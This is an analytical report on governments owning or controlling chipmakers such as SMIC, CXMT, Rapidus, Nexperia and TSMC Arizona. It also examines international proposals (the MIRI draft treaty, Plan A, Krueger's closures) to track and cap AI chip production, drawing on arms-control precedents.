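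Some of this money produced nothing, and the failures below are those that the soft budget argument predicts. Wuhan Hongxin, a foundry backed by a local government, planned to invest 128 billion yuan and collapsed without making a chip for sale. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed technology group, defaulted on its bonds in 2020, and a group of investors including state funds took it over. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained the Big Fund's head and several other people connected to it.

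SMIC has done much better. State-linked companies hold a minority of its shares, and state funds also own parts of its individual factories. These factory stakes let the government pay for new production lines without buying the whole company. In the third quarter of 2026, 34 per cent of SMIC's profit went to the outside shareholders of those factories and other subsidiaries.

SMIC's engineers have achieved a lot without EUV machines. Its newest process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 6-nanometre process, according to a laboratory estimate based on a Huawei phone processor and reported in Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí*. To do this, SMIC probably has to expose some layers at least four times. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the processor is still far less efficient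 than those of global competitors. SMIC also makes too few of these chips, which *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the skill of its designers.

SMIC's profits are a poor test of how well it is run. It made $428 million for its shareholders in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and earned 90.8 per cent of its revenue in China, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. American export controls stop Chinese AI firms from using TSMC's best processes, and SMIC is the only Chinese company that mass-produces 7-nanometre chips, so its customers have to accept its price increases. SMIC's managers say that much of the recent growth came from supporting chips, such as those that manage power, so it is hard to tell from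 the company's results whether its AI processors make money.

The memory maker CXMT has been a better investment. An investment arm of a development zone in Hefei, a city in eastern China, provided the first 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in 2016. When CXMT listed in Shanghai in July 2026, investors linked to the Hefei government owned 36.8 per cent, worth $31.5 billion at the listing price, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Chip Space Set For Fresh Volatility As China's CXMT Debuts Next*. The share price rose more than fivefold on the first day of trading.

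CXMT made 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 after losing 2.3 billion a year earlier, according to City News Service's *For China's Memory Chipmakers, Profits and Listings Bolster Global Stature*. The main reason was a worldwide memory shortage, which nearly doubled contract prices for DRAM in a single quarter. CXMT's technology still lags behind that of the three market leaders, but buyers now want any memory they can get.

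Hefei's investment could support either side of the argument. The city kept its stake in a loss-making company that many private investors would have left, and made a fortune when the shortage came. Without the shortage, the same patience might now look like a soft budget. Backing one company for ten years is also a large gamble with public money, and we can't tell from Hefei's success how many other cities lost similar gambles.

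State shareholders did not make CXMT put China's AI effort first, either. The country's AI chipmakers are severely short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but CXMT's listing documents set aside no money specifically for it, according to The Korea Herald's *Where CXMT's IPO money is going*. Almost 70 per cent of the 29.5 billion yuan for named projects goes to the kinds of memory the company already makes. This makes commercial sense, because a gigabyte of HBM needs about three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary memory. CXMT is developing HBM and raised more than its named projects need, so it may still spend more on HBM. But if Beijing wants HBM quickly, it will probably have to pay or order CXMT to make it, as it would with a private company.

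### Japan's Rapidus and JSR

Rapidus is the most ambitious recent attempt to create a leading chipmaker from scratch. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion. It licensed technology from IBM to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido, in northern Japan. No Japanese company had made advanced processors for many years.

Almost all of Rapidus's funding is public. The Japanese government had provided ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026, according to TechNews 科技新報's *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Corporate shareholders had put in about ¥175 billion, or 6 per cent of the combined total. Supporters of public investment would expect this, since shareholders such as Toyota and Sony would capture only a small part of the benefit to Japan. A sceptic would answer that the companies that know the chip market best have risked very little on Rapidus.

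Japan's government at first gave Rapidus only research grants and stayed out of management. It became a shareholder in February 2026. It took about 10 per cent of the votes and a golden share, and held the rest of its stake in non-voting shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors*. Private shareholders run the company, but if it gets into financial trouble, the government can convert its non-voting shares and take majority control. This arrangement protects public money, but it also lets managers expect a state rescue if the company fails.

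The state's role will grow in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, when the government plans to pay for factory buildings and equipment itself and exchange them for Rapidus shares, according to Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026). Public support should pass ¥3 trillion (about $19 billion) by the end of fiscal 2027. Rapidus needs about ¥4 trillion to reach its first production target.

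Rapidus's technical progress has been mixed. It opened a pilot line in April 2025 and had a working transistor just three months later, but a processor needs billions of transistors that all work together. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Rapidus had missed a summer deadline to demonstrate SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, and was dealing with contamination in its cleanroom. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* explains that chipmakers use SRAM as an early test of yield because its repeated pattern makes defects easy to find.

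On 3 December Rapidus postponed production of some of its chips to the year ending March 2029 or later. It said that potential customers now wanted more demanding specifications, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. Rapidus still plans to make standard chips for cars and robots by March 2028, but high-performance AI chips will come later, according to 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*. Rapidus expects most of its large orders to come from AI, so the delay could upset its plan to generate cash from operations in fiscal 2029.

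Finding customers may be even harder. Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies in early 2026, but in July it still had no firm order for large volumes, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). An executive at one potential customer told Reuters that the company could not return to TSMC if a move to Rapidus failed (Khaleej Times, *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*, 2026). An analyst in the same article thinks Rapidus could serve companies whose orders are too small to interest TSMC. Those orders might be enough for Rapidus to survive, but they would make it harder to reach an efficient size. Rapidus plans to start with 6,000 wafers a month, fewer than one of TSMC's mini-fabs produces, and grow to 25,000 within a year.

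Japan's purchase of the photoresist maker JSR was a much safer investment, because the company already led its market. Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund, offered about ¥900 billion for it in 2023 and took full ownership the next year. JSR's managers had asked for the deal because they wanted to merge Japan's many chip-materials companies into larger ones, and thought this would be easier without stock-market investors watching each quarter's profit. An early result was the purchase of Yamanaka Hutech, a small maker of high-purity chemicals, though this is a modest step compared with merging large photoresist makers. It is too soon to judge the investment. The fund also needs very different skills from those at Rapidus, because it is reorganising a successful business rather than inventing a new process.

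### Using a state-owned fab to make fewer chips

Most of these governments were trying to catch up with foreign rivals, and none bought a chipmaker to make fewer chips, so their experience is mainly useful to a government that wants a secure supply. It suggests that a state can provide patient capital and get a chipmaker started, but that public money alone does not produce good yields or loyal customers. This is tentative because there are few cases and other factors affected all of them, such as export controls at SMIC and the memory boom at CXMT.

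A government that wants to slow AI would learn more from the companies' financial accounts than from their track records. SMIC's third-quarter figures can be used to estimate roughly what halving output would cost. The estimate assumes that prices and depreciation stay the same and, optimistically, that all other production costs fall by half.

| SMIC, third quarter of 2026 | Actual | At half the output |
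|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.19 billion | $1.60 billion |
| Depreciation | $0.95 billion | $0.95 billion |
| Other production costs | $1.29 billion | $0.65 billion |
| Gross profit | $0.95 billion | About zero |

SMIC would lose its entire gross profit but still have to pay for research and administration, leaving it with an operating loss of about $240 million a quarter. The soft budget constraint, usually a drawback of state ownership, would be an advantage here because the state could accept these losses, while a private firm would close factories or fight the order in court. But taxpayers would lose roughly what the government would otherwise have had to pay to compensate private owners.

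A state's financial interest in a chipmaker could discourage it from cutting production. At the listing price, Hefei's stake in CXMT was worth more than twice the city's annual revenue, which would give the city a strong reason to resist an order from Beijing to cut production. The government would also need enough control to give such an order, which a passive stake like Washington's in Intel does not provide.

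A long slowdown would do damage that money could not quickly repair. Engineers learn how to improve yields by processing wafers, so they would learn more slowly at a fab running at half output, and the fab's best people might leave for one that was still growing. If the government later wanted full production, it could restart the idle machines much faster than it could rebuild the team.

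## What happens when one government takes over part of an international chain

A government that takes over a chip company gets the buildings and staff on its own soil. It still depends on other countries for the rest of the chain, and it can lose their help in four ways:

- Foreign suppliers can stop shipping materials or servicing machines. A fab cannot get round this with large stocks, because photoresist keeps for only months and lithography machines need regular parts and visits from the maker's engineers.
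- Key staff can leave, especially engineers on assignment from a foreign parent company.
- Customers can move their orders to other foundries.
- Another government can block exports from the company's plants on its territory, or take those plants over itself.

The Dutch government ran into the last of these in October 2025, four days after it took partial control of the chipmaker Nexperia.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

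Nexperia, once part of Philips, makes simple chips that switch or regulate electric current. It ships more than 110 billion products a year at an average price of about two cents. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion).

Nexperia has its head office in Nijmegen in the Netherlands. It makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, then cuts them up and packages the chips in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. About 70 per cent of shipments used to come from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

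The United States had put Wingtech on a list of companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The crisis began when it extended the restrictions on 29 September 2025 to any company at least half owned by listed firms, which included Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act. This 1952 law lets ministers order the owners of goods to keep them available for an emergency, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), and no minister had used it before. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government accused Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and the founder of Wingtech, of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity.

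For one year, Nexperia would need the government's permission to move parts of the company or dismiss executives, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). The minister, Karremans, could also block or reverse decisions that threatened the company's future in Europe. The order was a temporary veto rather than nationalisation, because the state bought no shares and left daily production alone. From the start, Karremans feared that the company might ignore the order and that Europe could lose crucial processes if they moved abroad, according to a letter described in NL Times' *New evidence*.

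Meanwhile, some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist company court in Amsterdam. On 7 October the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owned the shares but lost its majority of the votes. The government says it had no part in the case, and the court says the minister's order played no role in its later ruling.

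### China's export ban and the carmakers

On 4 October, China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished products. The Dutch order could not keep those chips available, because the plants were in China.

Carmakers use Nexperia's chips in parts such as windscreen wipers and electric windows. By the end of October, Honda had halved output at its Canadian factory and shut its Mexican one, according to Bloomberg News' *Global Carmakers Brace for Production Cuts on Chip Shortage* (2025). Volkswagen had secured enough parts to keep its German plants running for only another week, while Toyota was little affected. Honda's finance chief later put the loss at 110,000 vehicles in North America, WardsAuto reported. Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025) gives the cost as ¥150 billion, or about $1 billion, which is roughly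 half of Nexperia's annual revenue.

China lifted the ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November, after 50 days, and called China's steps a show of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in force.

### A company in two halves

Nexperia remained divided after the ban ended. Its Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plants, which it accused of ignoring instructions. The plants were short of wafers, and the European business had lost its largest packaging plant. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how directors had run the company, and described its production chain as "severely disrupted" (Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). The next month the head office disabled the computer accounts of all its Chinese employees, according to Tom's Hardware's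 *Wingtech posts $1.3 billion loss and faces Shanghai delisting*.

Each half has since rebuilt much of what it lost. Nexperia China began looking for Chinese wafers in late 2025 and started early production with them in July and August 2026. Its chief executive says delivery times for some parts have fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 weeks, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reported that the Dutch half had revenue of $389 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue was growing again but still about 25% below the whole company's quarterly average for 2025.

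Nexperia and its owner, Wingtech, have both lost heavily. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion of one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

Courts in China and the Netherlands have given conflicting orders. Wingtech is suing Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of control, and the court has frozen Nexperia's stakes in the five subsidiaries. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). In November the Dutch Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims it filed in China or face penalties of up to €300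 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

The court-appointed director and the share administrator are asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* (2026). Wingtech has rejected a plan to divide the company.

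The Dutch government can claim some success, because Nexperia's European factories and research are still in Europe. It is hard to say how much of the damage its order caused, because the American rule would have caused Nexperia trouble anyway, and the court dates the split within the company to the court's own measures, not the minister's. But a veto that lasted 50 days, over a company whose shares the state never owned, was enough to provoke an export ban. An outright seizure would probably provoke a response at least as strong.

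### How far simple chips are a guide to advanced ones

Nexperia China needed less than a year to replace its European wafers because many Chinese fabs can make simple transistors. No other company could replace TSMC's processors that quickly. A similar split in the AI chip supply chain would probably last for years, and the side without the advanced fabs would have much less to sell in the meantime.

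A halt in AI chip deliveries might be easier to handle in the first weeks than a halt in car chip deliveries. A carmaker cannot sell a car that lacks a two-cent chip, and many carmakers keep only a few weeks' stock. Data centres would keep running on the AI chips they already had. The damage would come later, when companies could not expand as planned.

An advanced fab would also be harder to run without its parent company. Nexperia's packaging plants do fairly standard work and could continue under local managers, but an advanced fab needs constant help from the engineers who developed its process and the companies that made its machines.

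Both chains are vulnerable because wafers made in one country are often packaged in another, whose government can hold back the finished chips.

### Moving production home: TSMC in Arizona

A government could avoid some of these problems by first bringing more of the chain into its own country. The largest attempt is TSMC's site in Arizona. TSMC planned to spend $12 billion when it announced the project in 2020. It raised the figure to $165 billion in March 2025, and has since raised its planned US investment to $265 billion. The US government awarded it $6.6 billion in grants.

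| Arizona plant | Process | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building complete, volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | First machines due in September 2027 |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm and A16 | Site preparation |

*Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (Observer, 2026) gives the dates for the second fab, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives those for the third and fourth. A16 is an improved process that follows TSMC's first 2-nanometre generation.

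The first fab works well. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in early 2025 that its yield was comparable to that of the company's plants in Taiwan. TrendForce reported that the fab made a profit of NT$4.2 billion (about $140 million) in the second quarter of 2025, its second profitable quarter in a row. That was only about 1 per cent of TSMC's profit.

Chips made in Arizona cost more than chips made in Taiwan, but not prohibitively more. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that the difference for her company was between 5 and 20 per cent. TSMC has told investors that its overseas fabs will lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later.

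TSMC originally planned for the first fab to process 20,000 wafers a month, about as much as two of its mini-fabs. At 29 working dies per wafer, as in the earlier yield example, the fab would produce 580,000 large dies a month. A B300 needs two, so the fab could supply about 3.5 million B300s a year if it made nothing else. This is about 13 per cent of the high-end AI chips in the DIGITIMES forecast for 2027. The real share will be smaller, since the fab also makes chips for phones and computers.

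Domestic production also comes late. TSMC took more than four years to get from the announcement to volume production, although it already knew how to make the chips. The second fab will start making 3-nanometre chips almost two years after TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. Of the nearly 20 chip and packaging plants TSMC is developing, 13 are in Taiwan.

Packaging is the most obvious gap. In October 2026, TSMC was still evaluating advanced packaging capacity in the United States. Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona but does not expect to start production there until 2028. TSMC also develops its new processes in Taiwan, and about half of the 2,200 employees at its Arizona site in 2024 had come from Taiwan.

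### Taiwan's limits on exporting its newest processes

Taiwan's chipmakers need government approval for large investments abroad. For years the government expected their overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind their best fabs at home, a policy known as N-1. In November 2025 a deputy science minister described a stricter version, N-2, which requires a gap of two generations.

The effect depends on how officials count generations. With 2-nanometre chips in production in Taiwan, 3-nanometre chips are one generation behind and the first Arizona fab's 4-nanometre chips are two behind. The second Arizona fab would meet an N-2 rule in 2027 only if Taiwan were making something newer than 2-nanometre chips by then, such as A16, and officials counted it as a new generation. Wei said in October 2025 that TSMC would upgrade Arizona to 2-nanometre and newer processes faster because of demand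 for AI, which would make the rule harder to meet (AZ Big Media's *TSMC revenue jumps 40.8%, looks to secure more land in Arizona*).

Taiwan also restricts the transfer of chipmaking knowledge. Its list of national core technologies includes processes for making chips of 14 nanometres and below, and anyone who steals such secrets for a foreign power can go to prison for up to 12 years. The chip industry is commercially valuable, but many Taiwanese also see it as a "silicon shield" that gives other countries a reason to defend the island. A government that believes this will not want its newest process to move abroad, however much money it is offered.

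### If the United States took over the Arizona plants

If Congress authorised a compulsory purchase of TSMC's Arizona plants, the government would get one working fab and a second whose machines were still being installed. The first fab's equipment already has the settings for 4-nanometre chips, so the fab could probably keep making them for a while if enough engineers stayed.

The second fab would be much harder to run, because it has never produced 3-nanometre chips in volume. TSMC would have little reason to send specialists to help the new owner, and Taiwan could forbid it. The finished wafers would still need packaging, most likely in Taiwan, where the government could hold up American AI chips much as China held up Nexperia's.

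The purchase would also put far more production at risk than it secured. Nvidia, Apple and AMD get most of their advanced chips from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. TSMC would probably cancel the rest of its American expansion. The United States could threaten to cut off the machines and software that TSMC needs, but carrying out the threat would stop TSMC from making chips for American companies.

A takeover by agreement would be much safer. In October 2026, TSMC was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project planned by Elon Musk's companies. Wei said TSMC would have to operate any shared factory, but that other ownership structures were possible, according to Observer. The US government might buy the Arizona buildings on similar terms. It would then own a fab that TSMC still ran, so it would earn a return on its money but have little control.

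### If Taiwan took over TSMC

The Taiwanese government would start from a much stronger position. A full takeover would give it the research centre, most of the engineers and nearly all the leading fabs and packaging lines, but the government would still need a great deal from abroad.

| Input | US owner of the Arizona plants | Taiwanese owner of TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, parts and service | Netherlands, Germany | Netherlands, Germany |
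| Other factory machines | Japan | United States, Japan |
| Wafers and photoresist | Mainly Japan | Mainly Japan |
| New processes and experienced engineers | Taiwan | – |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan, until about 2028 | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly South Korea | Mainly South Korea |
| AI chip designs and design software | – | Mainly United States |
| Fuel for power stations | – | Australia, Qatar, United States and others |
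| Rare earths used in machine parts | China | China |

Fuel would be Taiwan's most urgent need if the dispute led to a blockade. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy and in 2025 could store only about 11 days' supply of natural gas.

The American government could also respond by blocking new designs, software and spare parts, and by taking over TSMC's Arizona plants. Japan and Germany could take over the company's plants in Kumamoto and Dresden. About three-quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from North American customers. Customers could not leave quickly, because no other foundry has enough advanced capacity, but they would have a strong reason to pay Intel and Samsung to build more.

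If Taiwan's government took over TSMC but kept the managers and honoured every contract, other governments might do little more than complain. If it diverted or stopped production, they would probably retaliate, but they would also want an agreement soon because their own companies would be running out of chips. Taiwan already has the legal power to stop exports, so owning TSMC would add little to its influence abroad.

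### Joint control by a group of allies

Allied governments might avoid these failures by taking control together. If all six states involved in making a chip like the B300 took part, they would have less reason to cut one another off. Export controls on chipmaking machines are the best test so far of how well such governments cooperate.

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of other advanced equipment to China, without waiting for its allies. American firms complained that Japanese and Dutch competitors could take their customers. The three governments reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023, but Japan's rules didn't take effect until that July. The Dutch rules followed in September, almost 11 months after the American ones.

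China used the delay to buy machines. Its share of ASML's equipment sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, partly because ASML was filling older orders. Three days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The allies' control lists also did not fully match. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover, and the Netherlands did not take over licensing of those machines until September 2024.

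So these allies can act together, but slowly, and with one of them applying much of the pressure. Each government's part in the export controls was also fairly simple. It had to refuse certain sales under its own law, and its companies bore the cost. To control production jointly, the governments would have to agree on whose orders came first in a shortage, who covered the losses and whether a majority could overrule a member. South Korea would not easily let other countries decide who gets memory from SK Hynix.

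Smaller members would also worry about the largest one, and a country with a valuable chip company has reason to keep representing itself in trade talks. The Dutch government consulted its European partners over Nexperia, but exports resumed after a deal between the United States and China. Lee (2026) reported in *Netherlands presses China talks on Nexperia and ASML trade frictions* that Dutch trade officials were in Beijing in July 2026, trying to manage disputes over both companies.

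Allies have owned a sensitive industry together before. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium jointly, and their company, Urenco, is still a leading supplier. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German energy companies own the rest. But Urenco's founders were building a new industry, while allies who wanted to own the existing chip industry together would have to take over competing companies worth trillions of dollars, with shareholders all over the world. Joint ownership of a new plant, such as a packaging plant outside Taiwan, would be much easier to agree on than shared ownership of TSMC, and the plant would reduce one of the dependencies that make a takeover by a single state risky.

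## Tracking and capping chip output by international agreement

Governments can also jointly control chip output without owning any factories. Each regulates the companies on its own territory and lets the others check the results. Three proposals from people worried about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) would do this. Two would track new chips from the factory onwards, and the third would close the factories that make advanced chips.

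### The MIRI draft and its Article VI

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They want to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would form the first executive council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

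The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 16,000 would reach the upper threshold in less than two days, so inspectors need to know where new chips go.

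Article VI deals with chip production. It has four main parts:

1. Inspectors monitor AI chips from the fabrication of memory and processors until someone installs them in a monitored data centre.
2. A factory without effective monitoring must stop making AI chips until inspectors can monitor it.
3. Companies need approval to transfer chipmaking equipment, so that nobody can quietly equip an unmonitored factory.
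4. Governments may also agree on annual caps on AI chip output.

Monitoring starts with memory and processors because companies often make them in different countries. Inspectors who watched only final assembly could miss parts diverted earlier. The second rule bars chipmakers from selling AI chips until they admit inspectors, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate.

The draft does not require state ownership. TSMC and SK Hynix could keep their shareholders and managers, and unless their output were capped, they could still decide how many chips to make.

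### How a cap lengthens breakout time

Tracking cannot stop a government that leaves the agreement, expels the inspectors and uses all its chips to try to build superintelligence. The time it would need to build it is called its breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control. A cap lengthens this time by limiting how many chips the government has when it leaves and how quickly it can make more.

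If the project needs N chips, the government already has S and its factories make P a year, the wait for enough chips is

T = (N − S) / P

The table uses invented figures for a project that needs 10 million chips and a government that starts with 2 million.

| Situation when the government leaves | Time to get 10 million chips |
|---|---|
| No cap, factories make 8 million a year | 12 months |
| Cap of 1 million a year, no spare capacity | 8 years |
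| Cap of 1 million a year, idle machines bring output to 8 million after six months | 17 months |

The eight-year figure is too high in practice, because a government could build new fabs in two to four years. But the last row shows that a cap achieves little if factories keep their idle machines. A cap works much better with Article VI's control on equipment, which can prevent spare capacity.

A cap also does little if a government already has enough chips. Scher and colleagues accept that a breakout could be quick under their plan. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more if governments had instead decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI. To deter a breakout, they rely on verification and on penalties that start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project.

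### Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, aims for a slow, supervised path to superintelligence instead of a long halt. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains the chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and a later essay:

- Factories register, admit auditors from both the United States and China, and sell only to licensed customers.
- Buyers such as Google register and submit to inspection. They need further permission to resell chips.
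- Data centres register, meet high security standards and admit the other country's auditors. Their chips would eventually carry software that let either government halt the work.

Both governments would also limit how capable AI systems could be, and raise the limit together at the same rate. This would restrict training more than chip production, which keeps growing in the scenario. *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a commentary on the plan, describes auctioned permits for new compute, which would work like a quota that companies bid for.

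In the plan's timetable, the two governments reach a deal in 2029. Companies train more capable models under the rising ceiling in the early 2030s. They pause mid-decade, when AI reaches the level of the most brilliant humans, and use those systems for AI safety research. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

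Plan A avoids a longer delay partly because it expects the deal to break down eventually, and because hidden chips and better technology would become more dangerous with time. MIRI's team, by contrast, fears that a short pause might end before anyone had solved the safety problem.

### Krueger's plan to close the factories

David Krueger, an AI researcher, proposed in April 2026 that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies they closed and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps for well above the market price. Inspectors would check that other countries complied, and governments might watch former industry workers to make sure they did not start again elsewhere.

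The buybacks would cost less than closing chip companies. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Buying 450,000 chips at $80,000 each, twice the price of an H100, would cost $36 billion. Nvidia and TSMC alone are worth about $5.3 trillion, and a government that paid to close a company would get none of its future profits. However, a government that wanted chips for a secret project would not sell them at any price.

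Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have improved only modestly in recent years. But the most advanced fabs also make phone chips, and the American quartz mines he mentions supply material the whole chip industry uses. Closing the lines for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging first would make more sense, because they are used almost entirely for AI.

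### Counting what a factory makes

Chipmakers already keep many of the records that inspectors would need. A fab tracks each batch of wafers through hundreds of steps, and finished AI chips have serial numbers. Inspectors could link these records into a chain of custody, in which each company signs for what it receives and passes on. To catch false records, they could put cameras and seals on storerooms and loading bays, count stock during unannounced visits and check which chip designs the fab has masks for.

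High-bandwidth memory is a good cross-check. Nuclear inspectors compare the uranium that enters a plant with the uranium they can find or trace, and chip inspectors could do the same with memory stacks. Each Nvidia B300 needs eight stacks. The figures below are for an imaginary packaging plant.

| Memory stacks | Number |
|---|---|
| In stock at the start of the year | 300,000 |
| Delivered during the year | + 8,200,000 |
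| Used in 1 million finished B300s | − 8,000,000 |
| Scrapped while inspectors watched | − 150,000 |
| In stock at the end of the year | − 250,000 |
| Missing | 100,000 |

The missing stacks would be enough for 12,500 B300s, so the plant would have to explain where they went.

Processors are harder to count because inspectors have to know the yield, which is the share of dies that work. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month, each with room for 64 large processor dies, could hide 64,000 good dies a month by reporting a yield of 45 per cent when the true figure is 50 per cent. That is enough for 32,000 B300s. Inspectors would therefore need the test results and would have to watch the fab destroy its rejects. A cheat who smuggled the dies out would still need memory and packaging, and might have to deceive inspectors in three countries.

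Chipmaking equipment is easier to check. ASML could give inspectors a nearly complete list of its EUV machines, but the older lithography machines that SMIC uses for AI processors are far more numerous.

Inspectors would also need to know that a chip was what its maker claimed, especially if it had features for reporting or halting its work. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to detect tampering during design and manufacture. It finds that no single technique is sufficient and recommends several layers of checks.

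Counting chips at factories could start sooner than checking how people use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspection as possible immediately if inspectors have access to data centres, and chips that report their own location as a more technically demanding alternative. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would first have to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted.

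None of Plan A's monitoring technology is ready now, but Astral Codex Ten expects it to take only one to two years to develop. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that a training pause today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

### Lessons from arms control

The closest precedent for counting a factory's output is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union each let up to 30 foreign inspectors live near a missile plant, one at Votkinsk in Russia and the other at Magna in Utah, and check what left through the gates. The arrangement lasted 13 years. The inspectors did not need to see how the missiles were made, so similar checks could protect a fab's trade secrets. But AI processors are small enough to fit in a pocket, unlike missiles, so guards would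 have to search people as well as lorries.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships of five countries but had no inspections, and navies competed by building large cruisers instead. Japan's withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936, and it began building the giant battleship *Yamato* in 1937. The ship entered service in December 1941, so breakout took almost five years even with experienced shipyards. A country with working chip fabs could break out of a chip cap much faster.

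The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran resembles Article VI most closely. It capped Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and let inspectors monitor the production of their key parts. The deal aimed to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. The United States left in 2018, a little over two years after the deal took effect. In 2022 Iran removed 27 monitoring cameras, and inspectors could no longer be sure how many centrifuge parts it had made. Likewise, if monitoring of a chip factory were interrupted, nobody could later prove how many chips had left.

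Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted longer. Astral Codex Ten notes that START and its successor, New START, survived for decades before Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. Plan A is meant to be completed within a similar period.

### Whether the governments would agree

All three proposals require both the United States and China to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two governments agreed but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, developers in another country might catch up in a couple of years.

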